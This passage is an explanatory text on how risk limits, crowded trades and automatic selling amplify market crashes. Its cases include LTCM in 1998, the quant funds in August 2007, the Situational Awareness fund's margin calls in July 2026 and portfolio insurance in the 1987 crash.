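The Basel factor of three makes the loop much weaker. With the same $10 million of capital, a bank could hold only $29 million at a volatility of 5%, and m would be about 0.05. Averaging over sixty days also delays the effect of a sudden jump. But many banks set daily VaR limits for their traders, and these can force traders to sell immediately, long before the bank's regulatory capital runs short.

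### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), founded in 1994, was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated private fund for wealthy people and institutions. Its partners included famous traders and economists, among them the Nobel laureate Robert C. Merton, whose father, a sociologist, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy."

Many of LTCM's trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would converge. It would buy the cheaper of two bonds and sell the other short, which means selling a borrowed bond in the hope of buying it back for less. Such price differences are small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) puts the fund's returns after fees at about 40% in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997, the fund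 gave $2.7 billion back to investors but apparently kept its positions as large as before, leaving $4.8 billion of capital to support them.

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world moved into the safest and easiest-to-sell assets, so the gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August alone. At the end of the month it had more than $125 billion of assets and $2.3 billion of capital, a leverage ratio of about 54 to 1. It also held futures, swaps and options with a combined face value of over $1.4 trillion, though the amount at risk in such contracts is much smaller than their face value.

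LTCM had said its risk was similar to that of an unleveraged investment in the US stock market. Its trades covered many countries and asset types, and its models treated the trades as only weakly related. But nearly all of them depended on investors' willingness to hold assets that were risky or hard to sell. When that willingness fell everywhere at once, the trades lost money together.

The formula for the effective number of independent models applies to trades too. Twenty equally risky trades with an average correlation of 0.05 are worth about ten independent ones, but at a correlation of 0.6 they are worth only 1.6. The volatility of the whole portfolio rises two and a half times, even if no single trade has become riskier. (These correlations are illustrative, not LTCM's own.)

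Other institutions had made similar bets. *Systemic Aspects of Recent Turbulence in Mature Markets* (Schinasi, 1999) compares LTCM's reported $80 billion of arbitrage positions in US securities markets with a roughly estimated $3 trillion of similar exposures at commercial banks. Exposures on that scale make it hard to blame the turmoil on one reckless fund. *A Review of Financial Market Events in Autumn 1998* (Committee on the Global Financial System, 1999), written by a group of central bankers, lists the widespread copying of trading and risk-management strategies among the causes.

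By 21 September LTCM's trading partners were demanding as much collateral as they could get. Some valued its positions at the prices they would fetch in a forced sale, which increased the amount it owed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted talks among the fund's main creditors and encouraged them to find the least disruptive solution. On 23 September fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion of their own money for 90% of the fund. LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could lose $3 billion to $5 billion in total if it defaulted. They would have had to sell its collateral and replace its contracts in markets where they held similar positions.

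The Basel rules did not apply to LTCM, and demands for collateral did more than VaR limits to bring it down. Margin calls later did the same to quantitative funds in August 2007 and an AI fund in July 2026. VaR limits do more to explain why banks with similar positions might have sold instead of buying at low prices. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that LTCM's models underestimated the effect of the fund's own positions on the market, a fault that VaR models shared. Some of LTCM's futures positions made up more than a tenth of all outstanding contracts.

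The Working Group recommended, among other things, making capital rules more sensitive to risk. Two years later, a group of academics argued that this could make crises worse.

### When prudent banks destabilise a market

In 2001 the Basel Committee proposed Basel II, a package that would let banks use their own models for more types of risk. *An Academic Response to Basel II* objected that these models leave out the effect of banks' own trades, as do risk managers who treat markets like roulette, where the bets don't change the odds. In calm markets traders have different aims and their trades roughly cancel out, but in a crisis, banks with similar models may all sell the same assets.

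The rule can also keep buyers out of a falling market. Bolder institutions would normally buy cheaply when cautious banks sell, but a VaR limit prevents them from doing so. In simulations that the academics cite, prices fell further after a shock and took longer to recover under VaR regulation. Sometimes the market broke down when it would have kept working without the rule.

Their main example is the dollar's fall from 131 to 112 yen over two days in October 1998. Banks, hedge funds and companies had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, and they all tried to close those trades at once. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, also thought that this might have contributed to the yen's record one-day rise. But the sales the academics describe came from automatic orders to limit losses and from hedges against options, so the episode supports their claim that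 similar strategies are dangerous more than their claim about VaR.

*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) isolates the effect of the limit in a mathematical model. Financial institutions trade a risky asset with outside investors, such as pension funds, who buy more as the price falls and whose demand also shifts at random. The institutions care only about expected profit, but their VaR cannot exceed their capital. The model leaves out panic, copying and every other source of feedback, so any extra volatility has to come from the limit.

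The institutions need a forecast of volatility to calculate VaR, but volatility depends on how they trade. The solution is a fixed point, where the volatility they expect equals the volatility their trading produces. This fixed point depends on the size of the outside investors relative to the institutions' capital.

In this illustration, volatility would be 40% a year without the institutions. When they have plenty of capital, they buy as prices dip, which keeps volatility below 40%. As losses reduce their capital, the Value-at-Risk limit tightens until a fall in price makes them sell, and volatility climbs well above 40%. If they lose all their capital, they drop out of the market, and volatility returns to 40%.

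Investors appear to become more risk-averse all at once, although their attitude to risk hasn't changed. Otherwise unrelated assets can also start to fall together because the same institutions have to sell them. A portfolio that relies on low correlations, as LTCM's did, then loses its protection when it is most needed.

In the model, a long calm can also be dangerous because low volatility allows more leverage, and the extra buying raises prices and keeps volatility low. Given the same random shocks, prices rose further and then crashed harder with the constrained institutions in the market than without them. According to the paper, ordinary risk models underestimate risk in calm markets and overestimate it in a crisis.

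The model uses parameters that roughly match the daily returns of fairly risky shares but were not estimated from data. It shows that a VaR limit alone can produce sudden crashes and rising correlations. It can't be used to measure how much of the turmoil in 1998 was due to such limits.

### Evidence from bank balance sheets

Under the VaR rule, a bank holds just enough equity (its own capital) to cover its VaR. If VaR is v per dollar of assets, the bank can hold 1/v dollars of assets for each dollar of equity. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, tested whether large US banks behaved this way before and during the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

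The study covered five investment banks, including Lehman Brothers and Goldman Sachs, and three commercial banks with large trading operations. VaR per dollar of assets was stable from 2001 to early 2007, then rose by more than five pre-crisis standard deviations. Leverage fell by a similar number of its own pre-crisis standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. The ratio of VaR to equity barely changed because the banks had cut their assets enough to offset the higher risk per dollar, as the rule predicts.

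The rule implies that leverage should halve when VaR per dollar of assets doubles, but among the five investment banks it fell by only about a quarter on average. During the crisis itself, however, leverage fell roughly in proportion to the rise in risk.

There are two reasons for caution. First, total assets are the numerator of the leverage ratio and the denominator of VaR per dollar of assets, so a bank that sold assets for some unrelated reason would show lower leverage and, unless its VaR fell in proportion, higher measured risk. Second, VaR relied on past data, so it peaked in June 2009, about six months after option-implied volatility. Leverage had fallen most sharply in 2008, so the banks or their lenders were probably reacting to more than the published VaR figures.

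Adrian and Shin argue that a VaR rule can arise from lenders, without a regulator. A bank with a lot of debt is tempted to gamble because its creditors bear much of the loss, so they limit how much it can borrow. Under fairly general conditions, the best limit keeps the bank's probability of failure constant, as a VaR rule does. If Adrian and Shin are right, scrapping the Basel rule would not end the spiral, because lenders would still impose something similar.

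The same mechanism can affect households and companies that never trade in financial markets. Samiri (2024) explains that when banks expect more borrowers to default, a VaR limit can make them reduce their leverage, so lending falls by more than their losses alone would require.

### The case for VaR limits

A VaR limit can force a firm to sell, but the firm might have been in more danger without it. LTCM reached a leverage ratio of 54 because no regulator capped its borrowing and its lenders did not check its total risk. A firm with half the leverage has less to sell in a crisis, so a VaR limit may reduce the size of a selling spiral even though it makes the spiral possible.

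Zigrand and Danielsson, two of the best-known critics of VaR rules, model this trade-off in *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk*. In their model, firms borrow too much because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Regulation based on VaR can then make the whole system safer, but it also lowers liquidity, raises volatility and makes assets move together more closely. Whether the rule is worth having depends on whether the added safety outweighs these harms, and theory alone is not enough to determine that.

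In a survey of banks for the Basel Committee, published by the BIS, no bank lost more in any ten-day period in the second half of 1998, during the crisis, than the capital the new rule had required at the start of that period. Almost half reported no day on which losses exceeded their daily VaR, even though losses should exceed a correct 99% estimate two or three times a year. This suggests that many banks had estimated their risk cautiously and were under little pressure from the rule. The results don't rule out a selling spiral, however, because banks that sold early would also have avoided large losses while pushing prices down for everyone else.

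Banks' models were not identical either. *An Academic Response to Basel II* criticizes common methods of calculating VaR for giving very different answers for the same assets, which is in some tension with its warning that VaR makes banks act alike. In *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2007), Philippe Jorion found a fair amount of diversity in the trading results of large US banks. But models that disagree about the level of risk can still all show it rising after a bad week, and this shared rise matters more for a spiral than whether their estimates match.

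There is little direct evidence that VaR limits made banks sell. A good test would check whether, when volatility rose, trading desks close to their limits sold more than similar desks with room to spare. That requires daily records of limits and positions, which banks rarely publish. Adrian and Shin had only quarterly figures for whole banks.

The case closest to the theory is probably the Japanese "VaR shock" of 2003, when the yield on ten-year government bonds more than tripled within three months. Many observers blamed banks that had bought heavily while volatility was low and then had to sell as it rose. *The Impact Of Risk Management On The Recent Market Volatility*, in the trade publication GlobalCapital, also suggested that rigid VaR limits at Japanese deposit-taking institutions may have added to forced sales. These accounts are informed opinion, though, and bond yields were also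 rising in other countries that summer.

### Expected shortfall and stressed data

Regulators have since changed the formula and the data that banks put into it. In 2009, after VaR models had again underestimated losses, the Basel Committee required banks to add a second VaR figure based on a year of severe market stress. It later replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, also calibrated to a period of stress. Japan and Canada adopted the new rules in 2024, while the EU, the UK and the US delayed them.

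Expected shortfall accounts for the size of extreme losses, which VaR ignores, but on its own it hardly affects the spiral. For normally distributed returns, it equals 2.34 × σ × A, almost the same as the 99% VaR, and it rises just as quickly with volatility.

Using stressed data makes more difference. If the firm in the worked example had always used the stressed volatility of 5%, it would have started with a position of $86 million, and the rise from 4% to 5% would not have forced it to sell. It would also have had no reason to expand during a calm period. But losses would still reduce its capital, so after a 1% fall in the price it would have to sell about $6.5 million. A crisis worse than the one in the data would raise the volatility estimate, and lenders could still demand more collateral whatever the regulator's formula.

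To absorb losses in a crisis, banks need capital that they can use up without breaking a rule. Danielsson and colleagues illustrate this with a story from the economist Charles Goodhart. A traveller arrives late at night at a station with one taxi, but the driver refuses to take him because local rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times. Similarly, capital that a bank must always hold is of little use in an emergency. Danielsson and colleagues favour capital requirements that rise in good times and fall in bad ones.

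### An AI risk model trained on calm data

A machine-learning model may estimate volatility more accurately than the formula above, but accuracy on calm data doesn't remove the feedback. A model trained on a period when ten-day volatility was 4% may predict 4% correctly for months, but it learned from prices set when nobody was yet reacting to its estimates. As more banks use the model to set their limits, its errors lead them to sell at the same time.

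In the worked example, adding a second firm raised m from 0.65 to 1.3, enough to make sales grow instead of shrink. The price history could not have revealed this in advance, because m depends on other firms' holdings and limits. Training a more flexible model on the same prices would not solve this problem.

Adding past crises to the training data helps only partly. Danielsson and colleagues count fewer than a dozen episodes of extreme international turmoil in about fifty years, each with different causes. The price falls of 1998 also reflect the leverage, risk limits and models in use at the time. Retraining more often can make things worse if older crises lose their influence on the model, because its risk estimates then fall further in calm periods and jump faster when they end.

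A more useful test would simulate what happens when every firm that uses the model follows it at the same time. This requires data on positions, borrowing and the number of potential buyers, which no single bank has. A supervisor could collect the data, but banks would react to the results of its simulation too, just as they react to the existing model. A bank can still check how much of its position it could sell if its competitors received the same signal on the same morning.

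## Crowded trades: quantitative funds in August 2007 and an AI fund in July 2026

A trade is crowded when so many investors hold the same positions that they cannot all sell without moving the price. Each investor knows its own holdings but usually has to guess at everyone else's. Banks and funds had copied many of LTCM's bets before 1998. In August 2007 a different group of funds lost money together, although most had not set out to copy anyone.

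The quantitative ("quant") hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 used computers to pick shares from patterns in past prices and company accounts. Many were market-neutral, meaning that they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out. By the middle of the month, some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5% and 30%. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such move would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe.

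### A simple strategy as a gauge

Hedge funds rarely disclose their trades. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy that resembles what many quant funds did, and used its profits and losses as a gauge of what was happening to them. Every day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With N shares, the weight of share i on day t is

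w(i, t) = −(1/N) × (R(i, t−1) − Rm(t−1))

where R(i, t−1) is the share's return on the previous day and Rm(t−1) is the average return of all N shares. A positive weight means buying and a negative one means selling short.

Suppose four shares returned +3%, +1%, −1% and −3% yesterday. The average is zero, so the strategy shorts the first two and buys the last two, putting three times as much into the extreme pair as into the middle pair. If each share reverses a third of yesterday's move today, the strategy earns 1.67% on the value of the shares it bought. If each share instead moves another third as far in the same direction, the strategy loses 1.67%.

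Reversals are common because much selling has nothing to do with the company. An investor who needs cash sells and pushes the price down, the strategy buys, and the price recovers once the investor has finished selling. In effect, the strategy earns a fee for providing liquidity. It loses money when a large seller takes several days to finish, because the shares it bought one day fall again the next. A heavy loss on a day without much news is therefore a sign that somebody is liquidating a portfolio.

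Khandani and Lo applied the strategy to several thousand US shares from 1995 to August 2007. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably in part because more funds were competing for the same profits. Funds had to borrow more to maintain their returns. By 2006, a fund needed almost $8 of positions for each $1 of capital to match the strategy's 1998 return, with about $4 of shares bought and $4 sold short.

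### Four days in August

| Day | Return on the basic strategy | Return with 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The basic strategy lost 6.85% in three days. Its daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52% in 2006, so if the days were independent, this was a loss of 7.6 standard deviations for a three-day return. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday and didn't fall until the Thursday, when it lost 2.95%, so a market decline doesn't explain how the strategy's losses began.

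The daily returns of a fund with 8:1 leverage that held its positions all week added up to a loss of only 1.7%. If it had halved its positions on Thursday evening, it would have missed half of Friday's gain and lost about 13.6%. Many funds cut their positions before Friday, by choice or because they had broken their lenders' limits. Khandani and Lo call this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

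### One large seller?

Khandani and Lo attribute the August 2007 losses to the rapid liquidation of at least one large market-neutral portfolio. To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns, which pushes their prices down, and buys back the shares it has shorted, which pushes their prices up. The index therefore hardly moves, but any other fund with the same positions loses on both sides. Those funds then cut their own positions, which causes the next day's losses.

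Several details fit this explanation. The losses were heaviest among some groups of medium-sized companies, which suit quant funds best because the largest companies offer too little profit and the smallest are too hard to trade in bulk. The sharp recovery on Friday suggests that selling pressure caused the earlier falls, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. The timing also fits, because in early August firms were working out how much they had lost in July on investments tied to risky US mortgages. A firm that needed cash would probably have sold its shares first, because mortgage investments had become hard to sell. Mortgage losses may therefore have triggered the sale of unrelated shares.

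Quant funds had similar holdings mainly because of monoculture, rather than herding (copying one another). They searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used risk models from the same few suppliers, such as MSCI Barra and Northfield.

Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is indirect. They had no access to any fund's trades and warned that their hypotheses were tentative and "may be far off the mark". They also can't tell from their gauge whether the selling came from one very large seller or from ten medium-sized ones that all reduced their risk after the same losses on mortgages.

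Khandani and Lo's 2011 follow-up, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* and based partly on records of individual transactions, attributed the losses to two causes. Funds had been reducing their positions throughout July and the first week of August, and from 8 August the firms that normally buy what others are selling temporarily withdrew their money. When these buyers step back, even moderate sales can move prices a long way. The simulations pointed to a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August, a day before the original strategy's heavy losses began. Khandani and Lo also found that the unwinding of these portfolios continued until the end of 2007. A single forced sale may have started the worst week, but it can't account for all of these events.

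### A forecast becomes a fund

The second case began in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI systems could plausibly match human AI researchers by 2027, and that building them would require vast amounts of computing power and electricity. He then started a hedge fund with the same name to invest based on that forecast.

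The fund had about $1.5 billion in October 2025, when Goldman (2025) profiled its founder in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into...*. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. According to Fortune (2026), the fund bought shares in semiconductor, infrastructure and power companies and bet against industries that AI might hurt, including software.

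Large investment managers in the US have to disclose their US-listed holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP* shows the value in the fund's filings rising from $255 million at the end of 2024 to $13.7 billion in March 2026. The March total overstates the fund's bet on AI shares. Arkolith breaks it down into $3.9 billion of shares, $1.4 billion of call options, which gain when a price rises, and $8.5 billion of put options, which gain when it falls. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reports that the put options were on nearly all the major AI chip companies, so the fund was betting against part of the AI boom as late as March.

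By 30 June the portfolio looked very different. According to Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP*, the filing for that date lists $20.2 billion in holdings, more than half of it in the memory-chip makers Sandisk and Micron. Less than a week before the fund had to sell, Aschenbrenner told investors it had returned 439% in the first half of the year and asked them for more money, The Decoder reports, citing the Financial Times.

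### The margin calls of July 2026

AI shares fell during July. Hedgeweek points to doubts about whether technology companies could sustain their spending after Nvidia announced more than $750 billion of AI-related deals, and to an unexpected advance by a Chinese AI developer. Memory-chip shares fell by about 30%, and semiconductor shares had their worst month since 2002. The bets against software also lost money, and The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* describes the trade as collapsing "from both sides".

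The fund had borrowed heavily, and some banks had offered to lend it four to five times its capital, according to NDTV's wire report *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. Barclays had turned the fund away because it was so exposed to one sector. As prices fell, its lenders issued margin calls, and the fund sold shares to meet them.

Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the sales pushed prices down further and that rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, betting that it would have to sell more. Their forecast was self-fulfilling because the short selling lowered prices, which made further margin calls more likely. In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The comparison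 is fair for the lenders, because a bank that waits while others seize and sell their collateral may find that its own collateral is worth less than the loan.

Before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, Ken Griffin's investment firm, Citadel, bought most of Situational Awareness's public portfolio at more than 10% below market value. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported that Citadel took only the part financed with borrowed money, though some reports describe a sale of the entire public portfolio. The fund kept its stake in the AI company Anthropic, worth about $5 billion. Citadel had made a similar purchase in 2007, when it took over Sowood Capital Management's portfolio shortly before the quant funds' losses.

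The fund lost 67% in July but was still up about 80% for the year. A dollar invested in January had grown to $5.39 by the end of June, then fell to about $1.78 by the end of July. Anyone who invested on 1 July had 33 cents left of each dollar by the end of the month.

The reports of the fund's leverage are harder to reconcile. Roytburg describes the fund as borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. Even at three dollars, a 30% fall across the whole portfolio would have wiped it out (4 × 30% = 120% of capital). Either the leverage applied to only part of the portfolio, or the fund had reduced it before the worst of the fall. Its total assets reportedly dropped from $45 billion to about $10 billion. That is a drop of about 78%, compared with the 67% loss, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

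The losses spread to other firms, including Jane Street, a large trading firm that had invested in the fund. Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). Some of this came from the fund and some from its own bets on Asian shares. Jane Street then closed many of its losing positions and reduced risk in other strategies too. Losses at one firm can lead to sales of unrelated assets in this way, as Khandani and Lo suspected had happened in 2007.

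Shares in companies that the fund had owned rose on the day of the Citadel deal. Investors told Reuters that the purchase had helped steady the market over the last two trading days of July (Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie, 2026).

### Before the October selloff

Situational Awareness returned to public markets in September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, citing CNBC and regulatory filings, reports that on 30 September the fund held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company, and smaller stakes in other data-centre and bitcoin-mining companies. It also owned call options on Sandisk, Nebius and Bloom Energy. In October SharonAI fell 58% and Nebius 35%. The filing shows the fund's holdings only on 30 September, so the fund may have sold before those falls.

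In a letter dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner reported that the fund had lost 65% in the third quarter and was up 88.5% for the year to September. He also predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and expected most of today's companies to lose their value along the way (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). The fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, though he expects to short again and may borrow again at lower levels. The letter soon appeared online, so the public again has a forecast from someone who invests based on it.

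### How much did the fund move prices?

A reflexive account of the boom is easy to construct. The essays persuaded investors to give Aschenbrenner money, which he used to buy shares in the industries the essays had said would grow. Rising prices made the forecast look right, which brought in more capital and credit. Fortune (2025) described belief in the arrival of human-level AI as one of the most powerful forces in the AI economy.

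Other investors could also follow the fund. *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026), from the newsletter Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker, offered a calculator for approximating the fund's portfolio and an analysis of its holdings written by the AI model Claude. Buying shares because Aschenbrenner owned them is herding, and it could have given the fund more influence than its own purchases did. But the filings were a poor guide to the fund's positions in July. The latest one available at the start of the month showed its holdings on 31 March, when it still had large bets against chip companies. The fund did not have to publish its June holdings, which included huge stakes in memory chips, until mid-August.

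Its stakes were also small compared with the companies. Its reported shares at the end of June came to roughly 0.4% of Micron and under 2% of Sandisk. Positions of that size can move a price if the fund sells them in a hurry, but they cannot explain most of a long rise in companies with so many other shareholders. Technology companies really were spending heavily on data centres, and memory chips were in demand whatever Aschenbrenner had written. (The filings leave out some foreign shares and derivatives, so his total exposure may have been larger.)

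News that affected AI shares in general also explains much of the fall. Hedgeweek reports that Jane Street's hedges worked poorly because AI shares declined gradually over July instead of crashing at once. Situational Awareness's forced sales came mostly in the last week, after much of the fall. AI shares fell sharply again in October, when the fund had a much smaller public portfolio and had promised to run it without leverage. AI shares can evidently fall by a third or more without margin calls at the fund, although other leveraged funds may have been selling.

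The fund's influence was probably greatest in the last days of July, but the rebound on 30 July is weaker evidence of that influence than the August 2007 rebound was for the quantitative funds. This is because investors learned from news of the deal that a large forced seller had gone, and some may have taken Citadel's willingness to buy as a sign that the shares were cheap.

Better evidence would come from comparing the fund's holdings with similar shares it did not own. If its selling mattered, Sandisk and Micron should have fallen further than other chip companies with the same exposure to AI spending during the hours when the fund was selling, and recovered more after it stopped. If news caused the falls, both groups should have moved together. This test would require the time and size of each sale, which the fund, its lenders and regulators could provide, and a way to separate the fund's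 sales from those of traders betting against it.

To study the boom, researchers could check how prices moved in the hours after each quarterly filing. A jump in the prices of newly revealed holdings would suggest that followers were buying. If the jump faded within weeks, it probably came from temporary demand. A lasting jump would be harder to interpret, because Aschenbrenner may have spotted good companies early.

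Software shares are weaker evidence of liquidation in 2026 than shorted shares were in 2007. When the shares that funds had shorted rose in 2007, liquidation was the likely cause, because no common story linked hundreds of unrelated companies. In 2026, doubts about AI could have lowered chip shares and raised software shares at the same time, since investors had feared that AI would replace much software. The news alone could therefore have caused losses on both the fund's long and short positions.

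### Similar code and a shared thesis

The quant funds each held hundreds of positions, chosen by similar programs, and seemed well diversified. Situational Awareness had more than half of its reported US holdings in two companies that make similar products, and anyone could read the reasoning behind its investments. A bank could see that concentration in a list of the fund's holdings, as Barclays did. In 2007, a lender would have had to compare the holdings of many funds to spot the danger, because no fund looked concentrated on its own.

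Leverage made both groups vulnerable. Without it, Khandani and Lo's strategy lost only 0.43% over the week of 6 August, and an investor could have held on. An unleveraged owner of memory-chip shares would have had a painful July 2026 but no margin calls. A fund that borrowed could be forced to sell before prices reached the level it had correctly predicted.

The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness told The Free Press that the lesson of 2026 was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing the size of a bet that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For an investment with expected return μ above the cost of borrowing and volatility σ, a portfolio worth f times the investor's capital grows at a long-run rate of about

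fμ − f²σ²/2

above the borrowing cost, which is highest at f = μ/σ². If μ and σ are both 40% a year, the best f is 2.5 and the growth rate is 50%. But if crowding and forced sales raise the volatility to 60%, the best f drops to 1.1, and an investor who stays at 2.5 has a growth rate of −12.5%, even though the expected return is the same. (These numbers are illustrative.) The rule assumes that the odds do not depend on how much the investor and others have bet, which is not true of a crowded trade.

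### Why back-tests miss crowding

A back-test applies a trading strategy to past prices to see how it would have done. It normally assumes that the strategy's trades would not have changed those prices, or at most subtracts the cost of the firm's own trades. Suppose selling a portfolio in one day lowers prices by 0.2%. Twenty firms that hold the same portfolio and test their models separately will all find this cost acceptable. If they all sell on the same day and the effects add up, prices fall by 4%. A fund with $4 of shares for each $1 of capital then loses 16% of its capital, before counting any losses on its short positions.

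Including a past crisis in the test does not necessarily help. Khandani and Lo ran their strategy through August and September 1998, when LTCM was collapsing, and found no discernible effect on its returns. A quant fund that used 1998 as its stress test would have concluded that the strategy was safe. But the same strategy was riskier in 2007, because more money was invested in strategies like it and the funds running them probably used more leverage. A test on 1998 prices could not detect that change.

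The clearest warning in Khandani and Lo's data was the long decline in the strategy's profits, which a firm could read as a sign of crowding. Many funds responded by borrowing more.

Situational Awareness had a record of only about two years, most of it during a boom. Its 439% return was calculated using market prices, which are the prices for small trades. When the fund had to sell most of its portfolio at once, Citadel paid over 10% less than those prices. A fund that holds $3 of shares for each $1 of capital loses 30% of its capital if it sells them all at a 10% discount.

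## Automatic selling: the crash of 1987 and the flash crash of 2010

The funds that sold in August 2007 and July 2026 did so largely because their lenders had demanded money or might soon demand it. Investors can also commit in advance to a rule for selling as prices fall, and have a computer calculate how much to sell. By October 1987, US investors had put at least $60 billion of shares under a rule of this kind, which came from a formula for pricing options.

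### How to copy an option

An option gives its owner the right to trade an asset at a fixed price up to a certain date. A put option is a right to sell, and it works like insurance. Someone who owns a $100 share and a put at $90 can lose no more than $10 on the share, plus the price of the put. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a method for calculating what an option should cost. Scholes and Merton later became partners in LTCM.

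Their central idea was that an investor can copy an option. At any moment, some mix of shares and cash gains and loses as much as the option does. The right mix changes as the share price moves, so the investor keeps trading to adjust it. If the copy always ends up worth the same as the option, the two should have the same price, since otherwise traders could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference. The formula's inputs are the share price, the terms of the option, the interest rate and the share's volatility. Only the volatility is hard to look up. The argument assumes that prices move in small random steps, that trading is free, and that the investor's own trades do not affect the price.

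Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, realized in 1976 that pension funds could use this recipe to protect whole portfolios without buying expensive puts. He and his partners sold the service as portfolio insurance.

Suppose a share index stands at 100 and moves up or down by 10 points in each of two periods, and cash earns no interest. A fund has $102.5 million and wants to end with at least $90 million. Under the recipe, the fund starts with $75 million in shares.

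| Index | Trade ($m) | Shares after trade ($m) | Cash ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at the start | | 75 | 27.5 | 102.5 |
| Falls to 90 | Sells 22.5 | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Then falls to 80 | None | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Or recovers to 100 | None | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the index rises to 110 first, the fund invests all its cash in shares and ends with $120 million or $100 million. In every case it ends with the same amount as an investor who started with $100 million of shares and a put at 90. The extra $2.5 million is the price of the put.

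With a real put, somebody else has promised to pay, whereas the copied put works only if the fund can find buyers for $22.5 million of shares when the index is at 90. If the index drops straight from 100 to 80, the fund has no chance to sell on the way down and is left with $87.5 million, below its floor.

### October 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, reconstructed the crash from records of individual trades. It estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of assets, an amount that had grown more than fourfold during 1987. Portfolio insurance had also helped push share prices up, because pension funds that felt protected bought more shares.

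Most portfolio insurers traded stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500, because selling futures is quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. When futures are cheap relative to shares, traders called index arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, which passes the selling on to the stock exchange.

On Wednesday 14 October 1987, the US government announced a larger trade deficit than investors expected, which pushed up interest rates, and members of Congress proposed ending tax breaks for takeovers. Shares fell by about 10% in three days. A typical portfolio insurance model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a fall of that size. With $60 billion insured, this meant selling at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening. Other traders could tell that the insurers had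 fallen behind, and sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply. Over the weekend, an adviser told one portfolio insurance client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

On Monday 19 October the insurers sold almost $400 million of futures in the first half-hour. One institution sold 13 batches of shares, each worth nearly $100 million, before 2 p.m. The stock exchange's electronic order system then became so slow that many arbitrageurs stopped trading. Futures lost some of their main buyers and fell far below the value of the shares, which scared off potential share buyers. The Dow Jones index lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed down 22.6%. S&P 500 futures fell 29%.

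Over the day the insurers sold nearly $2 billion of shares and about $4 billion of futures, which was more than 40% of futures volume excluding the exchange's own market makers. They would have sold far more if they had fully followed their models. The Task Force concluded that an "illusion of liquidity" had led them to adopt a strategy the market could not support. Each insurer had seen that it could sell quickly in normal conditions, when the others were not selling too.

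### How much did portfolio insurance cause?

The trading records show who sold, but not how far prices would have fallen without the insurers. The CFTC (1988), the US futures regulator, rejected the "cascade theory", in which portfolio insurance and arbitrage trigger each other and push prices down. It argued that the theory explained at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, and that this adjustment was a result of the general fall, not its cause.

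The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of the futures traded, held its own inquiry, with Scholes as a member. Its *Final Report* (1988) attributes much of the apparent gap between futures and share prices to trading delays and late price reports. The Brady Commission agreed about Monday's opening, when many shares had not yet traded and the index still included their Friday prices. But it thought the gap in the afternoon was real and did serious damage.

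The best argument against blaming portfolio insurers is that foreign markets fell too. The economist Richard Roll found that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20% that October, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American product. On the Monday, London was already down 10% before New York opened. Part of that drop was a delayed reaction to Friday's sharp fall in US shares, because a storm had closed the London market that day.

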